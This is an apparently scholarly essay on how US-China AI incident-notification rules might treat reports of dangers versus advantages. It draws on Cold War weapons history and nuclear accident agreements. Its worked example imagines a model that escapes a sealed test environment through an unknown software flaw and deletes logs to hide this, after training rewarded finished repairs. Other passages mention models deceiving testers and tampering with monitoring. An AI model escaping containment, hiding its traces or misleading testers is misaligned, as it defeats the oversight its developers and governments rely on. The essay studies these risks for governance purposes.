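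The memo is at best evidence of Bostrom's attention hazard, and we can infer little from it about how a state would respond. Al-Qaeda had no cities or hospitals to protect, and it wanted to cause the kind of disaster both sides in an arms race would usually fear. A government that receives a confidential warning would also probably know already that biological weapons exist.

### Operation Shocker

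The best-known claim that false news of an advantage made a rival work harder concerns Operation Shocker. From about 1959, the FBI and the US Army used a sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as a double agent against Soviet military intelligence. Some of the papers he handed over described American success with a nerve agent that the Americans had failed to turn into a usable weapon. The Americans hoped that Soviet chemists would waste years trying to match it. David Wise told the story in *Cassidy's Run* (2000), drawing largely on the recollections of Americans who took part.

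Soviet chemists went on to develop powerful new nerve agents, including the Novichok group. Some accounts suggest that the false papers, which were meant to delay such weapons, encouraged this work instead.

There is little evidence for that. The published case includes no Soviet records showing that the papers reached the people who set research priorities or changed their decisions. The Soviet Union had other reasons to pursue nerve agents, since it already had a chemical weapons programme and could see a real American one. Some forms of Novichok are binary, meaning that two less dangerous chemicals mix to produce the nerve agent. The United States developed binary weapons first, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Rules* (2018), so Soviet chemists also had a real American example to follow.

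The evidence is better for a parallel story about biological weapons. In the late 1960s, the United States used double agents, among them the Soviet general Dmitri Polyakov, to suggest falsely that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The summary line of Garthoff's article *Polyakov's Run* (2000) asks whether American intelligence was "being a little too clever". Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, call the operation "a horrendous mistake". But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they conclude only that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their programme.

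The United States genuinely renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme. If American deception contributed to that expansion, it did so by making a true American statement harder to believe. A government that wants a rival to trust its warnings about AI would have the same problem if its intelligence services were also feeding that rival false reports on the subject.

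### Which cases fit the simple claim

| Case | What the news revealed | What followed | Fit with the simple claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test | An advantage | The United States pursued the hydrogen bomb | Good, though Cold War tension also pushed it that way |
| Castle Bravo | Both | Soviet development continued, and governments later restricted tests | Fair, but the restrictions took nine years and spared the weapons |
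| Nuclear winter | A danger | No clear change at first, then a disputed part in Soviet disarmament | Weak |
| Al-Qaeda memo | A danger, as Western officials described it | A small weapons programme | Poor, since a warning of danger may have encouraged the group |
| Operation Shocker | A false advantage | Soviet work on new nerve agents | Good if the story is true, which nobody has shown |

These cases support the claim about competition more than the claim about caution. After learning in 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the United States decided within months to pursue the more powerful hydrogen bomb, despite written warnings of danger from its own scientists. None of the cases here shows a government slowing its weapons development soon after learning of a shared danger without another strong reason to do so.

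These cases are a poor sample, however. People remember them because something dramatic followed, or because they make a good story about warnings that backfired. Few people write books about news that produced no reaction. The 1949 advisers, for example, said new reactors could be used to make radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Both superpowers explored these weapons, but they never became an important part of either arsenal. A list of famous arms races leaves out abandoned weapons like these, which makes competition look more automatic than it was.

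Caution is also harder to see than weapons building, because a government that quietly cancels a project after reading a worrying report may leave only a line in a budget, while one that builds a bomb eventually tests it. Historians may miss cautious Soviet decisions especially, since Soviet archives are less open than American ones.

Four of the five cases come from a single rivalry, so they are not independent tests. No government in these cases learned the news through an agreed procedure, such as those that states set up for nuclear accidents in 1971 and 1986. Washington detected the Soviet bomb from the air, and Moscow read about Bravo in American publications. A better test would list every occasion on which one state learned of a rival's new weapon or of a danger they shared, regardless of what happened next, and count how often development then sped up or slowed down.

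## Whether notification rules should treat the two kinds differently

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without publishing any rules for it, so the officials who write those rules can still decide whether dangers and advantages call for different messages. They have four basic designs to choose from:

- A single duty: each government promptly reports every crossing on an agreed list, in the same detail, whichever kind it is.
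- Dangers first: each government promptly reports crossings that reveal a danger, but withholds or delays news of crossings that reveal an advantage.
- Incidents only: each government reports events that have done harm or come close to it, whatever ability caused them, and keeps laboratory findings to itself.
- Split content: each government promptly reports both kinds, but describes a danger in detail and an ability only coarsely, and adds help for defence.

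Incidents only has the clearest precedents, in two agreements about nuclear accidents.

### What two nuclear agreements require

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war on 30 September 1971. Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of war. It must also do so if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. Each side must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

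The agreement does not list what a message should include. A government could comply without revealing how its weapons worked or how many it had. Even under the clause on launches, which concerns tests of a highly strategic technology, a government only has to announce the launch, not describe the missile. The aim was to stop one side from mistaking an accident or a test for an attack.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires notice when an accident meets three conditions. The accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity, such as a reactor or the transport of nuclear waste. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border,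 or be capable of crossing one, and be potentially significant for another state's radiological safety. The convention sets no numerical threshold for "significant", so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release qualifies.

That state must notify the countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "forthwith". It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about:

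- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- the cause and likely course of the accident, as far as they bear on the release across borders
- the type and quantity of radioactive material, and how the release will probably behave over time
- the weather, and the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site

It must also send updates, answer reasonable requests for more information, and keep a contact point available at all times. It can mark information as confidential. The list does not include the facility's purpose, and nearly everything on it helps a neighbour protect its people.

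The listed activities do not include nuclear weapons, so a government has no duty to report an accident with a warhead. They do include "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which seems wide enough to cover a reactor in a submarine. Article 3 allows states to report other nuclear accidents voluntarily. In a note of 24 November 1986, China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) promised that China would voluntarily report accidents outside the compulsory list if they might have radiological effects across borders. The note does not mention weapons, but its wording would cover a warhead accident that spread plutonium abroad. Egypt's declaration on ratifying the convention, published by the IAEA, refers to offers of voluntary notice from China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States.

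The convention therefore treats two kinds of danger differently. Plutonium from a warhead can harm a neighbouring state just as fallout from a power station can, but states accepted a duty to report accidents at power stations and made only a voluntary promise to report those involving warheads. Governments negotiating over AI may well want a similar exception for military systems.

Neither agreement requires a government to report a danger discovered before anything has gone wrong. If engineers found a serious flaw in a common type of reactor, the convention would not require their government to tell anyone until an accident happened. A deceptive model in a laboratory is much like that flaw, because it too can be discovered before it causes harm.

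### Incidents only, and the triggers that experts suggest

Three experts told VOA what might trigger use of the US-China channel, and all three described incidents. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into deliberate attacks that use AI, and accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. She said both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

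These suggestions would produce different rules, as four invented events show.

| Event | Triolo | Chan | Sisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital's network | Report | Report | Report |
| An American agent under test enters a Chinese website and does no damage | Report | Probably no report | Report |
| A model deceives its testers in an American laboratory | No report | No report | Perhaps, as unexpected behaviour |
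| A model breaks into a practice network as instructed | No report | No report | No report |

Only Sisson's wording might cover a crossing that reveals a danger before any harm occurs, and none of the three wordings would cover one that reveals only an advantage. But none of the experts told VOA that governments should keep quiet about crossings, so their comments don't show that they oppose a wider rule. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the definition of an incident would include a stolen model. Such a theft would matter a great deal to both governments even if the model had never misbehaved.

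The best argument for requiring notification only of incidents is that both governments might follow the rule. The sender wants to show that it did not order an attack, and the victim of an intrusion often has its own records, so it can check part of the message. Officials don't have to decide whether the ability behind an incident is a danger or an advantage, and they reveal little that the victim could not eventually work out.

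The main drawback is delay. If American testers found a fault that Chinese models probably shared, Beijing would hear about it only after someone's model had caused trouble.

### The best case for each of the other designs

The other three designs are logical options, and none of the experts quoted above argued for them. Each has something to recommend it.

A single duty is the simplest of the three to apply. Company safety policies already put cyber offence and loss of control under the same headings, so governments could adapt an existing list of thresholds. If both sides complied, silence would mean that neither had found anything on the list. That would be reassuring, since governments often overestimate rivals they know little about.

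Reporting dangers first looks best in the racing test. In the running example, the rival kept racing after a mixed report raised r to 0.05 and V to 200, because its expected gain of 60 exceeded its expected loss of 50. If the sender reports the danger but can hide the ability, V stays at 100 and the expected gain at 30, so the rival holds back. Delaying news of the ability could also give the sender time to repair its own networks before a rival learned that someone had automated hacking.

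Split content is meant to have a smaller version of the same effect without keeping the ability secret. If a coarse description raised V only to 150, the expected gain would be 45, just below the expected loss of 50. The rival would also get help with its defences, so it would have less to fear from being behind.

Cold War rivals shared information selectively in this way. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. The paper also discusses the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over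 one another's territory with cameras and other sensors limited to a resolution that all parties had accepted.

### What rivals can share most safely

Bucknall and his co-authors wanted to know when cooperation on AI safety becomes a danger to national security. They identify four risks:

- Safety research may make AI systems more capable everywhere. For example, a common method of training models on human feedback makes them both safer and more useful.
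- Cooperation may help a rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It may expose sensitive information about something other than AI. Two countries that jointly assessed the threat from AI hacking might have to discuss weaknesses in their own power grids.
- It may give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

They judge infrastructure, such as shared computing power, and evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do, to be more challenging for rivals. They think agreed protocols are easier, as is research on verification, meaning ways to confirm a claim about an AI system.

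Protocols carry less risk because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Bucknall and colleagues count standards for AI incidents as protocols, and say they would have to specify the type and size of incident to report, what information to share, and with whom. Verification is fairly safe when it only confirms a claim one side has already made. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, or one side might plant a flaw in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Developing the tools in public, and paying people who find flaws in them, would make such sabotage harder.

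Evaluations are riskier to share because good testers try to get the best performance they can out of a model. Simply telling earlier models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. A government that shared its testing technique might therefore also share a way to make models more capable. A scored test of a dangerous ability could also help a developer that wanted to build that ability, by showing whether each new version was getting closer.

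For notification, this suggests that two rivals could more easily agree on a reporting form than agree to fill it in. The definitions, deadlines and headings are a protocol, but the test results entered under the headings come from evaluations and are sensitive. A single duty covering both kinds of warning would require the most disclosure of these results, and a duty limited to incidents would require the least.

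Bucknall and his co-authors assessed research cooperation rather than emergency messages, and they did not try to measure the benefits of each area. They also warn that states often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. A state that led in automated hacking might try to set the reporting threshold just above its own models' abilities.

### Relabelling a crossing

Any rule that separates dangers from advantages gives governments a reason to choose the label that suits them. The two kinds differ in what a report leads the rival to believe. The sender can't observe that, so a workable rule would need to rely on what testers see. One test is whether the system acted against its instructions. A model that hides its own mistakes would count as a danger, and a model that breaks into a practice network when told to would count as an advantage. But this test would wrongly count a model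 that helps novices make known biological weapons as an advantage, because the model is only doing what it was asked. Drafters would have to list that case separately.

Mixed crossings are the easiest to abuse. Suppose an American model escapes from its test environment. Under a dangers-first rule, an agency that wanted to keep the model secret could classify the escape as a cyber skill and send no notice. An agency that wanted to slow China down could report an ordinary fault as an alarming loss of control. These tricks would do less damage under a split-content rule, because a notice would go out either way and only its detail would change.

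Governments could also evade the designs without labels. Under a single duty, a government could give its testers poor tools so that they don't find a crossing. Under a duty to report only incidents, it could describe a break-in as an authorised exercise, though the victim's records might contradict it.

Governments could reduce the room for relabelling by agreeing that certain findings always require a danger notice, whatever else the model can do. Escape from a test environment, deleted logs and false reports to testers would be obvious candidates. Delayed disclosure is also better than permanent secrecy, because if each side had to disclose a withheld crossing after, say, six months, the other could check whether the original label was chosen honestly. The nuclear convention goes further by providing for arbitration or referral to the International Court of Justice when states disagree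 about how it applies, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

### What silence reveals

A rival that knows a government reports only dangers can learn something when no notice arrives. Suppose that 20 per cent of new American frontier models reveal only a danger, 30 per cent only an advantage and 50 per cent neither. Suppose also that developers restrict access to 80 per cent of the models that reveal something and 10 per cent of the rest. If Beijing sees a company restrict a model and there is no notification rule, it should put the chance of a hidden advantage at 53 per cent. Under a dangers-first rule, if no notice has arrived, it should put the chance at 83 per cent, because it can rule out a danger.

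Sending a routine message on a fixed date would not solve this, because a rival state would draw the same conclusion from a message saying that testers had found no danger as from silence.

The leak is less serious than it may appear, since Beijing would learn only that a useful ability probably existed, while a single duty for both kinds would tell it what the ability was. But a government left to guess may guess too high. After the Soviet Union boasted about missiles it didn't have, the United States built far more missiles than it needed. A general statement such as "this model is stronger at cyberattack than earlier ones" could be less provocative than unexplained silence.

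A rival learns the most from silence under a single duty or a split-content rule, provided it trusts the sender to comply. Without that trust, silence could mean either that testers found nothing or that the sender is cheating. The rival learns much less from silence under an incidents-only rule, because a silent state could have any level of ability.

The number of notices a state sends also reveals something about its AI work. If Washington sent six danger notices in a year and Beijing sent one, Chinese officials might conclude that American developers were well ahead or that American testers were more thorough. They could not tell which from the notices alone.

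### Danger notices that give away an ability

A sender often can't describe a dangerous system without revealing what it can do, and adding detail to make the warning believable reveals more. This is especially a problem for notification rules that put dangers first.

The nuclear convention suggests sending only what helps the other country limit the harm. If a model had tampered with a monitoring program, a notice written this way would explain how to detect the tampering but leave out how testers got the model to do it. This rule can still reveal how a weapon was built, because it would allow countries to share fallout measurements. After Castle Bravo, Joseph Rotblat in Britain used such measurements to infer that the bomb contained a large amount of fissile material. Emanuel drew much the same conclusion from the published American doses in a 1955 Soviet report, since declassified.

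Under a split-content rule, the sender accepts that the warning will reveal some of the model's ability and tries to control how much. It might share a test for deception, which is useful mainly for catching deceptive models, and withhold the tasks that measured the model's hacking. An incidents-only rule leaks ability too, because describing an attack reveals the skill behind it, but the victim already holds much of the evidence. A single duty includes no safeguard against such leaks, though its supporters could argue that rival developers are often only months apart, so the secret would not have lasted long.

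Companies also disclose abilities themselves. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly, and Britain published detailed test results. No government can withhold from Beijing what a company has put on its website, so a dangers-first rule would have little effect on such abilities unless the government also controlled what its developers published.

### When a hidden ability comes to light

A rival may eventually learn, through spies, leaks or an attack, both that the ability exists and that the sender withheld it. In the racing test, V then rises to 200 after all. If the rival also decides that the earlier danger notice was a trick, its estimate of r falls back too, leaving it further from restraint than a full report at the start would have.

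How much a hidden ability alarms the rival that discovers it probably depends on what the two sides had promised to disclose. Under a dangers-first rule, both have agreed that advantages may stay secret, so a hidden hacking model breaks no promise. Under a single duty, the same discovery is proof of cheating and would cast doubt on every other message. The stricter rule is therefore more reassuring while both sides follow it but more damaging when one is caught breaking it. Under a split-content rule, the rival already knows roughly what exists, so later discoveries should shock it less. An incidents-only rule involves no promise about abilities, but it also does nothing to prepare the rival for the news.

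A fixed maximum delay would help here too. If the rival knows that the sender must disclose any withheld ability within six months, it has less reason to fear a secret that is years old. But six months is a long time in AI development, and the limit would do little to reassure a rival that thought it was about to lose the race for good.

### Making an assurance believable

A government that reports a powerful ability may also want to promise not to attack with it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask what could make such a promise credible. They examine an extreme case in which the United States gains a large enough lead in AI to threaten another country's survival, and that country considers a preventive war.

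They regard a private diplomatic assurance as weak evidence, because a state loses nothing by giving one. A promise is more convincing if the state would lose a lot by breaking it. In their model, an aggressive state that would gain 100 by using its lead to attack, and lose 40 for breaking its word, still gains 60 overall. It keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least 100. Spending money in advance does not make the promise more convincing, because the money is gone whether or not the state attacks, and it still gains 100 by attacking.

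Two further problems make promises about AI hard to believe. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. And the officials who make a promise may change their minds or leave office.

Patell and Guest discuss several ways to make an assurance stronger:

- The government could make the promise in public, so that breaking it would damage its reputation at home and abroad.
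- It could place something valuable under another country's control. For example, American companies could keep many of their AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.
- It could make the harmful use difficult or impossible, perhaps by building models that refuse to help with attacks on other countries.

They consider the last approach the most powerful in principle but very hard to carry out. Users can often get models to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse. The rival would have to confirm that nobody had altered the model and that the United States was not hiding another one.

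An assurance can also reveal the ability it concerns. Patell and Guest note that changes to the Pentagon's rules on secret weapons programmes might suggest that new AI-derived weapons were coming, which could intensify the competition. They think the benefits would probably outweigh this risk. The risk would be smaller if the assurance came with an advantage notice, because the notice would already have revealed the ability. Under dangers first, by contrast, a government could hardly promise not to use an ability it had not admitted to having.

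Saying that the model belongs to a private company would probably not reassure Beijing much. Patell and Guest cite research that found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's successes as a sign of American state power.

A hacking model also offers much less than the power to threaten a country's survival, so a smaller penalty might be enough. Patell and Guest themselves argue that reassurance is easier when the rival is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible or whether the United States would abuse it. In that case, a little more reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

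For cyber abilities, helping a rival with defence could serve as an assurance. Suppose an American model has found 200 serious flaws in software that Chinese hospitals use, and Washington makes sure that the software's makers repair them. Chinese engineers can check the repairs, and American intelligence services give up the use of those flaws, although the model can still look for more.

### A worked notice for a mixed crossing

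Suppose that on 4 May, testers at an American company ask a new model to repair a program inside a sealed test environment. In 6 of 20 runs, it gets out through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, then deletes the log entries showing this. The model never leaves the company's computers. This is a mixed crossing because the model has acted against its instructions and shown that it can find and use an unknown flaw without help.

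The table shows what Washington might send to Beijing under each design. Its headings are adapted from those in the nuclear convention. The "incidents only" design would require no message in this case, so its column shows what Washington would send if the model had gone on to enter a Chinese university's network.

| Field | Single duty | Dangers first | Incidents only, if the model had got out | Split content |
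|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Three days after the finding | Three days after the finding | A few hours after discovering the intrusion | Three days after the finding |
| Time and source | 4 May, with the names of the company and model | 4 May, an American developer | Time of the intrusion and the network addresses involved | 4 May, an American developer |
| What went wrong | It escaped and deleted logs in 6 of 20 runs | It deleted logs in 6 of 20 runs | It entered the university's network, and nobody ordered it to | It escaped and deleted logs in 6 of 20 runs |
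| Suspected cause | Training rewarded finished repairs without checking how the model made them | Same as single duty | Under investigation | Same as single duty, with advice on checking for similar training |
| Ability shown | It finds and uses unknown flaws, with full test scores | Nothing, or a separate notice after six months | Only what the university's records would show | "Can escape some common test environments" |
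| Software flaw | Full description, including how the model used it | Nothing | The flaw, if the model used it against the university | Name of the software and how to protect it, but no working attack |
| How to look for the same problem | All test tasks and tools | Compare the logs with a copy that the model cannot alter | Signs of intrusion to search for | Same as dangers first, with sample tests for log tampering |
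| Steps taken | Developer has suspended testing and restricted access | Same as single duty | Developer has stopped the model and cut its network access | Same as single duty |
| Assurance | None required | None, since the notice admits no ability | The intrusion was not an attack | The software's maker has the details and is preparing a repair |
| Follow-up | Contact point and monthly updates | Contact point and monthly updates | Contact point and daily updates until both sides close the case | Contact point and monthly updates |

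The dangers-first notice omits the escape because describing it would reveal the ability. A Chinese expert would probably still ask how a model in a sealed environment reached the logs. If the rules required states to answer questions, as the nuclear convention does, Washington would have to explain the escape or refuse to reply, and Beijing would learn a lot from a refusal. Omitting the escape also deprives Chinese developers of the most useful warning, since they may be relying on the same software to contain their own models.

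The single-duty notice gives them that warning, but it also includes a working method of attack. Beijing could use that method against any organisation that had not yet repaired its software, including American ones. For that reason alone, Washington would be unlikely to send the notice.

The field for the software flaw is the hardest to get right under split content. If the maker needs two weeks to repair the flaw, naming the software on 7 May would give Chinese developers time to protect their test environments, but Chinese intelligence services would also learn where to look. Waiting for the repair would protect everyone else but leave Chinese models behind a faulty barrier for another two weeks. One compromise would be to recommend on 7 May that developers add a second, different barrier around every frontier model under test, and to name the software once the repair is ready.
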